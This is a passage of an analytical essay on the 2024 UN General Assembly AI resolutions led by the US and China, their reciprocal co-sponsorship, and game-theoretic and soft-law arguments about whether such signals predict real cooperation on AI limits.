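# What US and Chinese co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions says about the prospects for AI cooperation

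## The two resolutions of 2024 and what co-sponsoring means

In 2024 the UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted two resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265), adopted on 21 March. China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311), adopted on 1 July. Each country also co-sponsored the other's resolution, which means it added its name to a draft the other led. Neither resolution is legally binding.

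The exchange drew notice because the two governments are rivals in AI. Ten days before the July adoption, the US Treasury had proposed to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI. Any international limit on advanced AI would also have little effect without both countries. In reciprocal co-sponsorship, two states each co-sponsor a resolution that the other leads. It matters here because it might be evidence that the US and China would also cooperate when doing so meant spending money, revealing secrets or giving up freedom of action. Whether it is depends partly on what a government does when it co-sponsors, and on what these two resolutions called on it to do.

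### How a draft becomes a resolution

One state, the lead sponsor, drafts the text, runs the negotiations and introduces the result. *Action Phase*, a United Nations guide to how the Assembly takes decisions, uses the term "main sponsor". Both AI drafts went to the plenary (the full Assembly) without passing through a committee. The lead sponsor of such a draft normally negotiates first and tables (formally submits) only the best version it can get. The UN Secretariat then translates the draft into the six official languages and circulates it to all members.

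Most of the bargaining was over by the time the public could read these drafts. The US draft is dated 11 March, ten days before adoption. China's is dated 25 June, six days before adoption, and the UN General Assembly adopted that draft's operative paragraphs unchanged.

Negotiations on the US resolution took nearly four months, according to the *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the United Nations General* (2024). American officials said they had worked with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (2024). Axios' *Scoop* credits developing countries with new language on threats to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to AI. China held four rounds of consultations with member states on its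 own resolution, plus bilateral exchanges, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

Other states can join as co-sponsors at the lead sponsor's invitation. Those that sign before the draft is tabled are listed on it, and those that join later are listed in an addendum. States can join until the resolution is adopted, and under the United Nations guidelines on submitting drafts, a delegation can do so from its seat in the hall by pressing a button. The published resolution does not list its co-sponsors.

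Both AI resolutions passed without a vote, which means that no state asked for one. A single formal objection is enough to block consensus, so a state's silence is some evidence that it accepts a text. The evidence is weak, because a government with considerable objections may still let a text through if most other members want it or if it would rather not stand alone. Adoption without a vote was also ordinary for the Assembly, although DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) described the unanimity as a rarity. WFUNA (2025), the World Federation of United Nations Associations, counts 331 resolutions in that annual session and notes that most resolutions since 1975 have passed without a vote. The meeting that adopted the US text also proclaimed an International Year of Peace and Trust and an international day against organised crime, according to the United Nations' *General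 Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

Neither the resolutions nor co-sponsorship creates a legal duty. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations, but the Assembly cannot enforce them. A state that ignores a resolution it co-sponsored may still have to explain why.

### What a co-sponsor's name is worth

The UN's procedural guide describes co-sponsoring a text as giving it strong support, and the lists of co-sponsors suggest that governments treat it as a choice. Russia took part in the talks on the American draft and let it pass without co-sponsoring it, then co-sponsored China's three months later. Cuba did the same, and was among the first to back the Chinese text. India, Argentina and the Philippines co-sponsored only the American one.

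So co-sponsoring a resolution means more than staying silent, but it was also very common. The two final lists of co-sponsors share just over a hundred names. Anyone who argues that US and Chinese co-sponsorship reflects a special understanding has to account for the roughly one hundred other governments that also co-sponsored both resolutions.

Published counts of co-sponsors differ, sometimes widely, mostly because people counted at different times. For the Chinese resolution, *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024) gives "over 27 developing countries", while most news reports give more than 140. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft, China and 27 other countries were sponsors when the text was tabled. Another 115, including the United States, had joined by the time it was adopted, bringing the total to 143.

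The American resolution followed the same pattern. Its draft carried 55 names, including that of the United States. The United Nations record of sponsors added at the adoption meeting has 68 new ones, China's among them, for a total of 123. (Lederer gives 123 co-sponsors besides the United States; the lists come to 123 with it.)

The early co-sponsor lists look much more like two camps than the final ones do. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia sponsored both drafts as tabled. The American draft's first sponsors included most US allies in Europe and Asia, while the Chinese draft's included Iran, Pakistan, Venezuela and many African countries. China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's resolution late. China was not a sponsor of the American draft of 11 March, nor was it among the governments that endorsed that draft three days later in the *Joint Statement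 on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

Shortly before the vote, Axios reported that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, had won China over after working to do so since December. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) says that China joined "at the last minute". That could mean China was reluctant, or that it waited until it could get the most for its support. Neither outlet reported what, if anything, China got in return.

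### What the Assembly asked for

A resolution has a preamble, which gives background, and numbered operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants. The verbs that open the operative paragraphs show how strongly the Assembly is urging action. In the American-led text it "resolves" to bridge digital divides and promote safe AI, then mostly "encourages", "calls upon" and "acknowledges". The Chinese-led text uses much the same range of verbs. No paragraph in either text begins with "decides", the verb the Assembly normally uses to set up a body or start a formal process.

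| | Resolution 78/265 (US-led) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 55 on the draft, 123 at adoption | 28 on the draft, 143 at adoption |
| Subject | Safe AI in the service of development | Help for poorer countries in building and using AI |
| Human rights | A paragraph of its own, with a call to stop some uses | General respect for rights, no call to stop anything |
| Technology access | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | The same terms, plus voluntary joint laboratories and training centres |
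| Role of the UN | A unique contribution to global consensus on safe AI | A central role in development cooperation |
| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Money | No sum | No sum |
| New body | None | None |
| Deadline or reporting duty | None | One report by the Secretary-General, at the 80th session |

Paragraph 5 of the American-led resolution comes closest to a prohibition. In it, the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is a demanding request at face value, and China endorsed it as a co-sponsor. But the paragraph doesn't identify any such systems or assign anyone to decide which ones qualify, so a government can endorse it and still believe that its own systems are acceptable.

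Most of the safety content is in paragraph 6, which lists seventeen measures. They include testing systems for risks before deployment, letting users and outsiders report vulnerabilities and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks, including those of advanced AI systems. The list is a fair sketch of what a domestic safety regime might contain, but the Assembly only encourages these measures "where appropriate" and in line with each state's priorities, and information is to be shared "on mutually agreed terms". *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, concludes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, no process for drafting a treaty and no form of international AI governance.

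The Chinese-led resolution is about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computing, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The Assembly encourages states with the means to offer training, technical assistance, policy exchanges and joint research. Human rights appear in the preamble and two operative paragraphs, but nothing matches the earlier call to stop using certain systems. The resolution also covers safety much more briefly. The preamble refers to states enjoying "equal opportunities" in the design and use of AI, and the same sentence mentions respect for intellectual property. Any transfer of technology again depends on mutually agreed terms, so companies and governments can decline to share theirs.

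Two passages show that each lead sponsor got less, or gave away more, than its public statements suggested. One concerns the UN's role. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said Beijing wanted to highlight the central role the organisation should play in AI governance. But in paragraph 12 the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation", which is narrower and which the UN has long played. On AI itself, the preamble gives the UN system "an important role" in capacity-building.

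The other concerns trade. In paragraph 6 the Assembly calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems. On the day of adoption, Fu used this line against American investment restrictions. Nearly the same words were already in paragraph 9 of the American-led resolution, where the Assembly recognised a need for more collaboration to create such an environment. The Chinese-led text turned the phrase into a separate call on the international community. The United States co-sponsored that text too, presumably because the words oblige nobody to do anything in particular.

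Paragraph 15 of the Chinese-led resolution contains the only task with a date. It requests that the Secretary-General report to the General Assembly's 80th session, which began in September 2025, on the challenges developing countries face in AI capacity-building, with recommendations. UN staff have to prepare the report "within existing resources", so it needed no new money from member states.

### What the two governments said

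American officials presented the March adoption as a success for US leadership. Sullivan said the world now had a "baseline set of principles", in a statement that did not mention China. Vice President Kamala Harris, in her *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024), called the resolution a historic step towards clear international norms. Thomas-Greenfield was a little more careful. DW quotes her as saying, "I'm not overplaying it, but it's an important first step." According to Mishra's report for the UN's news service, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, she also hoped the talks would serve as a model for discussions of military AI, which the resolution leaves out.

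In July, Fu told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. He said China was "very appreciative of the positive role that the U.S. has played" and looked forward to closer cooperation with the United States on AI. At the same press appearance, he said China was "firmly opposed" to the Treasury's proposed investment rule and asked Washington to lift the restrictions. In his view, the rule would divide the world over AI standards and regulation, and it did not foster the inclusive business environment that the Assembly had just called for in a resolution both countries had co-sponsored. His remarks appear in an Associated Press story on ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

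Nate Evans, spokesman for the US mission to the UN, responded the next day that negotiators had shaped the Chinese-led text so that it would "further the vision and approach the US set out in March", and that the United States had worked to strengthen its language on human rights and safe AI. LatestLY's *UN Adopts Chinese Resolution with US Support on Closing the Gap*, an updated version of the Associated Press story, carries the statement. Xinhua wrote that the resolution fully embodied the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals that President Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the American-led text likewise comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden issued that month. Each government could co-sponsor the other's resolution and still tell its audience at home that the Assembly had endorsed its own programme.

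### Four levels of follow-through

Whether the two signatures predicted anything depends on what came after them, and "cooperation" is too loose a word to measure that with. Four levels of follow-through make a better yardstick:

1. Further words. The Chinese-led resolution is itself an example, since its preamble reaffirms the American-led one.
2. Standing bodies and meetings, such as a yearly session at which AI officials from both capitals work through a fixed agenda.
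3. Money or information actually exchanged. If one government warned the other that an advanced AI model had failed dangerously, that would count.
4. Limits on conduct that others can check, for instance a ceiling on certain kinds of AI training, with foreign inspectors in the data centres.

The levels are ranked by how much they demand of a government. One with no intention of cooperating can produce more words with little effort, and can attend meetings at the cost of some air fares and staff time. It would find the third level uncomfortable and the fourth very hard to fake. States need not reach the levels in order (two governments could share a warning without any standing body), but a higher level is better evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices to cooperate. The 2024 resolutions are at the first level. The Secretary-General's report doesn't move them higher, because it is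 only more words, and neither Washington nor Beijing had to write it.

Early press coverage suggested three readings of the episode worth testing. Bloomberg called the Chinese-led resolution "largely symbolic". On that reading, the signatures were a message that each country could send without giving anything up. They bound nobody and left nothing to check, so we should expect only words to follow. Thomas-Greenfield's "first step", and Axios's remark that China's move hinted at further cooperation on AI safety, point to a second reading, in which soft law (written commitments that are not legally binding) prepares the ground for binding agreements. If that is right, the two countries should move up the levels over time. The third reading also comes from the Bloomberg story, which describes a tug of war between two adversaries jockeying to write the rules. A contest for influence could produce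 many resolutions, and even some new institutions with rival patrons, but very little at the third and fourth levels.

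## The view that the co-sponsorship was cheap talk

Bloomberg judged the Chinese-led resolution "largely symbolic". Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, has a more exact term. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and the listener can't verify it. Co-sponsoring the two AI resolutions comes close to meeting all three conditions.

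Cheap talk can be sincere, but the listener can't tell whether it is. If a government that would never accept limits on its AI had as much reason to co-sponsor as one that would, an observer learns almost nothing from seeing it co-sponsor.

In *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that cheap talk can matter. They imagine an employer with two vacancies, one demanding and one easy, and an applicant who alone knows her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer should ignore her, even though she may say the same thing. Farrell and Rabin think listeners handle this in ordinary life by asking, "Why would she want me to think that?"

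The 2024 co-sponsorships aren't encouraging evidence, because Washington and Beijing both want to seem cooperative to each other, whether or not they intend to cooperate. A reassured rival may race less hard or relax its restrictions on technology and investment.

### How much a biased sender can convey

Most relationships fall somewhere between full trust and none, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through in that middle ground. Their model has a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who has to act on it. Suppose that Beijing is the sender and that what it knows is how far it would go in accepting limits on AI, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (strict limits with inspectors). Washington is the receiver. It thinks every value equally likely, hears Beijing's message, and then decides how much restraint to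 offer in return. (The roles could just as well be the other way round.)

Washington wants its offer to match the true value, *t*. Beijing, the sender, wants a somewhat more generous offer, *t* + *b*. Both sides know *b*, which is called the sender's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual offer and the one it wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.

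Washington can't trust exact reports here. If it believed whatever number it heard, Beijing would add *b*, and if it subtracted *b* to compensate, Beijing would add *b* twice. Vaguer reports can be credible, though. Suppose Beijing says only which of a few intervals contains its true value, and Washington responds with an offer at the middle of that interval. To exaggerate, Beijing would have to name a higher interval, and the resulting offer may be higher than even Beijing wanted.

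A sender whose true value sits exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred offer must lie halfway between the intervals' midpoints. It follows that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1, the length of the whole scale. Since *L* must be greater than zero, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1. The largest *N* that satisfies this is the greatest number of messages the receiver can usefully tell apart.

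If the bias is small, say *b* = 1/20, three intervals give 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, but four give 1.2, which is too much. Beijing can therefore send three distinguishable messages, covering roughly 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. If *b* = 1/4, two intervals give exactly 1, which is already too much, so Beijing sends the same message whatever the truth is and Washington learns nothing from it.

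Even with the small bias, the three messages are not equally informative. An admission of great reluctance narrows the truth to about an eighth of the scale, while the friendliest message covers more than half of it. So many kinds of sender would choose the friendliest message that a receiver can't infer precisely how cooperative any of them is. Co-sponsoring a resolution is about the friendliest message a government can send in the General Assembly short of leading one, and in 2024 roughly a hundred other governments sent it along with the US and China.

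Nobody can measure *b* for a real government, so the model doesn't prove that the co-sponsorships were empty, but it does suggest that a small bias would be enough to make them so. A government with a *b* of 1/4 wants the other side to be more generous than the facts justify by a quarter of the scale, which doesn't seem large for rivals in a technology both consider strategic.

### Why a promise to cooperate may not be believable

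Co-sponsorship also looks like a statement of intent, such as "we will cooperate if you do". Economists use a separate set of games to model such statements, and the most relevant is one that the game theorist Robert Aumann described in 1990. Two hunters, A and B, each choose between hunting stag (cooperating), which takes both of them, and hunting rabbits (defecting), which each can do alone. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

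| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players do best when both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is also stable, because a player who expects the other to cooperate gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. A quick promise might therefore seem enough to secure it.

Aumann thought it wouldn't. Suppose A has privately decided to defect. A still wants B to cooperate, since that gives A 8 rather than 7. So A will promise to cooperate whatever it plans to do. B can work this out, so it learns nothing from the promise. B also has good reason to be careful, because it gets 0 if it cooperates alone. With these payoffs, B should cooperate only if it is more than 87.5% sure that A will.

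Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that a believable promise might have. A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

Changing the 8 to a 6, while keeping the same promise and the same reward for cooperating, makes a defector worse off when the other player cooperates than when both defect. A player who plans to defect would then prefer that the other defect too (7 rather than 6), and so has no reason to promise cooperation. By Farrell and Rabin's tests, the promise now has both properties and B can believe it. Cooperating is also less risky for B, who needs to be only 70% sure that A will cooperate.

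A lot depends on whether a government that plans to defect would still gain from its rival's cooperation, as with the 8, or would not, as with the 6. Some of what the two resolutions cover may be like the 6. If two countries agree on a common format for labelling AI-generated content, a government that secretly plans to use another format gains little from its rival's compliance. Limits on advanced AI are more like the 8, because a government that intends to race ahead would benefit if its rival slowed down, and would say whatever helped bring that about.

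In the laboratory, people behave mostly as Aumann predicted. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) describes an experiment in which 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester played games of this type for money, each time against a new partner. Half of them could announce their intentions beforehand. In one version, a defector earned the same whatever the partner did, so nobody had a reason to mislead. In another, as in Aumann's game, a defector earned more if the partner cooperated, and so had a reason to mislead.

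Players promised to cooperate about equally often in both versions of the game (86% and 81% of the time). Of the pairs who both promised to cooperate, 137 of 148 did so in the version where players had no reason to mislead, compared with only 32 of 130 in the version where misleading was to their advantage. Even in that version, announcements raised mutual cooperation from 5.5% of plays to 18.5%, which gives some support to Farrell and Rabin, who accepted the force of Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. In the other version, announcements raised it from 2% to 70%.

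Clark and colleagues also ran a third version that resembles the change from 8 to 6. Promises became more reliable, and players kept 18 of 25 agreements to cooperate. But only about half of the announcements were promises to cooperate, because many players who didn't expect to cooperate said so. That makes the length of the UN's co-sponsor lists seem slightly weaker evidence, since one possible reason for almost everyone making a promise is that there is no penalty for making it falsely.

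The laboratory evidence is mixed. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, found strong coordination in a game of Aumann's type when the sender chose a message first and an action afterwards. Clark and colleagues' players also announced before they acted, so the order can't fully explain the difference in results. But it may matter for governments, which in 2024 were far from having to decide on binding limits. A government that hasn't yet decided isn't hiding a plan to defect, but its promise is also weak evidence of what it will do.

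For some people even Aumann's game is too optimistic, because they think the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two players get 7 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. Defecting is now better whatever the other does. A promise to cooperate is neither self-signalling nor self-committing, since a player who convinces the other still gains by breaking it. Talk can't help unless it changes the payoffs, for instance by threatening a penalty. (Real people cooperate in this game more than the theory allows, often treating it as though they would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates.)

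I think it is fair to call this the crux — and the co-sponsorships themselves can't settle it.

If either government would keep racing even if it were certain that the other had stopped, observers should ignore its friendly statements. If both fear a race more than they want to win one, such statements could help, but only if each government can tell whether the other's promises are sincere or made for advantage.

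### Signals that cost something

The usual remedy for cheap talk is a signal that an insincere government wouldn't want to send. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer later, typically from voters or other domestic audiences, if they don't follow through. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) treats these as two of the main ways international institutions might influence states.

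Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the government does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the government can recover some of them by doing what it said it would. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made signals more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

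*Decoding Intentions* (2023), written by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI. The examples below come from that paper.

| Mechanism | When the government pays | Example in AI policy | Did co-sponsorship do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | Slightly |
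| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | Only some diplomats' time |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres | No |
| Reducible costs | At once, partly recoverable | Investment in AI models that people can interpret | No |

In 2024, each government put far more work into negotiating the resolution it led than into co-sponsoring the other's. Each would have had reason to negotiate its own resolution whatever it thought about limits on AI.

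Tied hands are a more serious possibility. CSET's brief lists "votes in multilateral bodies" among the ways to tie hands, which seems to cover the General Assembly. It also mentions that a government's public commitments can expose it to charges of hypocrisy. Fu Cong tried to hold the US to such a commitment when he used the Chinese-led resolution, which it had co-sponsored, against the US Treasury's proposed investment rule.

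Fu could call the American rule inconsistent with the resolution, but this did Washington little harm, because it could answer that the resolution didn't mention investment in AI companies and that security was a separate matter. A public commitment constrains a government most when an audience can see a breach and cares about it. The AI resolutions were too vague for a clear breach, and probably few American voters or Chinese officials knew that their government had co-sponsored one.

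Powerful AI raises a further difficulty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They describe two problems. First, a very large shift in power could make today's penalties trivial, because a government might accept any amount of embarrassment in exchange for lasting dominance. Second, leaders and their intentions change. The American administration that co-sponsored China's resolution, for example, left office within seven months.

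Patell and Guest think sunk costs are an especially weak signal in this setting, because an aggressive government has more to gain from calming its rivals than a restrained one does and so will make the same sacrifices to look harmless. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, although they cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that such audience costs can make assurances credible. Their scenario is extreme, and they expect reassurance to be easier if rivals are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible at all. Even so, co-sponsoring a resolution is certainly not enough to reassure a rival if even mobilising real resources might not be.

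### How far a signature should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much co-sponsorship should change an observer's view. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a given government is willing to accept real limits on its AI. Suppose also that 95% of willing governments and 85% of unwilling ones would co-sponsor a resolution like those of 2024.

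Out of 1,000 such governments, 300 are willing, and 285 of them co-sponsor. The other 700 are unwilling, and 595 of them co-sponsor. About 32% of the 880 co-sponsors are therefore willing, so seeing a government co-sponsor raises the observer's estimate that it is willing from 30% to about 32%.

Opening some data centres to foreign inspectors would be a harder signal to send. If 60% of willing governments would do it and only 10% of unwilling ones, the estimate rises to 72%. How far the estimate moves depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 6 here and about 1.1 for the co-sponsorship, so it hardly matters that fewer willing governments would send this signal. Moving the estimate as far would take sixteen signals as weak as the co-sponsorship, and they would have to be independent of one another, which diplomatic gestures seldom are.

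| Willing governments that send the signal | Unwilling ones that send it | Estimate if the government sends it | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 32% | 13% |
| 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

The observer would have learned more from a refusal to co-sponsor than from the signature. In the first row, a refusal lowers the estimate from 30% to about 13%. On these numbers, Thomas-Greenfield mainly prevented a bad signal by winning China over.

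The 85% is the weak point in the example. Most of the hundred-odd countries that co-sponsored both resolutions have no advanced AI to limit, so their willingness to sign is weak evidence of how an unwilling superpower would behave. A rival has extra reasons not to sign, including pride and reluctance to give the other side a diplomatic success. If only half of unwilling governments in that position would co-sponsor, the estimate rises meaningfully, to 45%. China's delay in co-sponsoring gives some support to a figure below 85%, since it suggests that Beijing did not sign automatically.

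But China may have hesitated for reasons unrelated to limits on AI, such as the human rights language or the prospect of needing American support for its own text. Its signature would be evidence that it is willing to accept limits only if the prospect of accepting them had made it hesitate, and neither resolution contained any limits.

### When free words do carry information

Several theorists have shown that talk can matter even between adversaries. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that must each decide whether to build new weapons. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side build them, but the worst outcome is to be the only one without them. Each government knows its own cost of arming but can only guess the other's. A few will arm no matter what the other does.

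Those few can be enough to make every government arm, even though almost all would rather not. Suppose governments' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 10, arming against an unarmed rival brings a gain of 0.5, and being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 12. These figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is Baliga and Sjöström's. At first, only the 5% of governments with costs below 0.5 are sure to arm. Given a 5% risk of meeting one of them, governments with costs up to about 1.1 also prefer to arm, which brings the share to 11%. That raises the risk again, and the share climbs to 17%, 25%, 34% and eventually 100%.

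Talk can break the spiral of fear in the outcome that Baliga and Sjöström construct. Peaceful governments say they are doves, and so do the most aggressive, who want their rivals unarmed. Governments in between call themselves hawks, because they care most about knowing what the other side will do, and an open declaration makes that clear. Since these governments don't claim to be doves, a government that does is most likely peaceful, and fear stops spreading. If governments that would arm no matter what are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

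This answers the claim that words between rivals are worthless, but only if governments determined to race regardless are rare and some of the others choose the unfriendly message. Both conditions are doubtful for 2024. Washington and Beijing both chose the friendly message, and it's hard to see what a moderately tough government would have gained by declining, because a refusal at the UN wouldn't have settled what either side did next with its AI. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a message is uninformative if every kind of government sends it. In their model, the most dangerous governments also call themselves doves. Their historical example is Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's with no intention of respecting the limit.

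They also class arms control treaties as pure cheap talk when no authority can enforce them. On this view, a treaty without enforcement would have much the same problem as the resolutions, which is a reason to hesitate before dismissing the resolutions simply because they weren't legally binding.

Reputation can also make diplomatic statements credible. The political scientist Anne Sartori argued in 2002 that governments hesitate to bluff, even in private, because if they are caught, others will be less likely to believe them next time. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) thinks history shows that such reputations matter, while acknowledging that some scholars disagree. Washington and Beijing deal with each other constantly, so each has a reputation to lose.

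However, the argument depends on the chance of getting caught. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how the US and China might check each other's compliance with a deal, sets the goal of making it hard to lie undetected. It assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Detecting cheating on that scale is a hard technical problem, but it hardly arises for the 2024 resolutions because they contain few promises definite enough for a government to lie about.

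Trager's own explanation is that talk can be informative when it risks provoking a harmful reaction. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as it could, that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. The reply took no resources to send, and no public audience heard it, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. If Germany hadn't cared about Austria-Hungary, it would have had no reason to risk its relations with Russia by hinting that it did.

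This example is persuasive mostly because the message was unwelcome. The US and China each welcomed the other's co-sponsorship, so neither risked angering the other. Trager even finds that determined states sometimes hide their determination so that the other side won't prepare, which is a reason to discount friendly gestures. China might have risked a reaction only from partners, such as Russia, that had not co-sponsored the American text. But Russia hadn't blocked the text either, and a nonbinding resolution probably didn't endanger Beijing's relations with Moscow.

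Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard case of cheap talk, but they regard sustained diplomacy as noisy evidence, and repeated contact can show whether a government's aims are changing. They also value diplomacy because it provides the meetings, relationships and channels through which governments can negotiate more demanding commitments. Co-sponsorship could be useful in that way even if it showed almost nothing about a sponsor's intentions, provided the two governments followed it with such negotiations.

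## The view that declarations are a first step towards binding rules

People who call the 2024 resolutions a first step can accept most of the argument about cheap talk, because their view doesn't depend on co-sponsorship showing what Washington or Beijing intended. They claim that a written text affects what governments, officials and campaigners do afterwards, even if some of its sponsors meant very little by it.

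Linda Thomas-Greenfield called the American-led resolution a first step, but she didn't say the steps would end in a treaty. According to UNA-NCA (2024), the Washington-area chapter of the United Nations Association, the US wanted the resolution to guide the UN's Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding set of commitments on digital technology, and the work of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which could only make recommendations. So the next steps she had in mind were also soft law. The idea that soft law eventually hardens into legal obligations comes mainly from scholars of international law and politics.

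### Why governments start with soft law

Many lawyers divide agreements into binding and nonbinding ones, but Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a scale with three dimensions, which they take from Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and others. *Obligation* is whether a text legally binds the states that accept it. *Precision* is how exactly it describes what they must do. *Delegation* is whether they have given someone else the authority to interpret it and monitor them. The weaker an agreement is on any of the three, the softer it is, so even a treaty can be soft if it is vague enough for each party to do as it likes.

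The 2024 resolutions are weak on all three, so states could harden them in several ways without writing a treaty. For example, they could list the AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, or appoint a body to decide which ones do.

Such changes might matter more than legal form. In a 1991 article reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007), the political scientist Charles Lipson calls the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in international affairs. No court can enforce a state's promises the way a domestic court enforces a contract, so states have to enforce their bargains themselves. Lipson also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union restricted certain nuclear weapons to meet the limits in SALT II, an arms treaty that never came into force.

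Lipson argues that governments may choose an informal agreement to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, stay able to change the terms, or reach a deal quickly. All four reasons could apply to AI. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a limit on the computing used to train a model might be obsolete before the Senate voted on it. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, likewise argue that states choose soft law when they are unsure whether the rules they set now will suit later conditions.

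Soft law also has lower *sovereignty costs*, meaning that a government gives up less control over sensitive matters. Binding rules on advanced AI could have very high sovereignty costs, because foreign inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets.

Two governments that sincerely wanted limits on AI might well begin with a nonbinding resolution, so choosing one is not a sign of bad faith. But Lipson thinks the flexibility of informal agreements also makes them easier for governments to abandon. And when governments skip the ratification debate, nobody finds out how much support the commitment has at home. Such debates also bring together the officials and interest groups who later keep an agreement going.

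### How a declaration could lead to something more

Abbott and Snidal, as Shaffer and Pollack summarise them, describe three pathways to deeper cooperation. States can sign a general treaty and add detail later, a small group can make an agreement and admit others over time, or states can begin with a nonbinding text and later make binding commitments. The 2024 resolutions belong on the third pathway, but supporters of the first-step view still need to explain how a nonbinding text leads to binding commitments. This could happen in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

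One mechanism is shared vocabulary. Once 193 states have allowed a phrase into a resolution, the next drafter can copy it without reopening the argument. A week before the American-led resolution passed, Thomas-Greenfield said that it would establish a "shared vision" of AI as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving and responsible (United Nations, *Linda Thomas-Greenfield (USA) on the resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). If this mechanism were working, we would expect later texts to use and define these words, so that a government could no longer call any system it liked "responsible".

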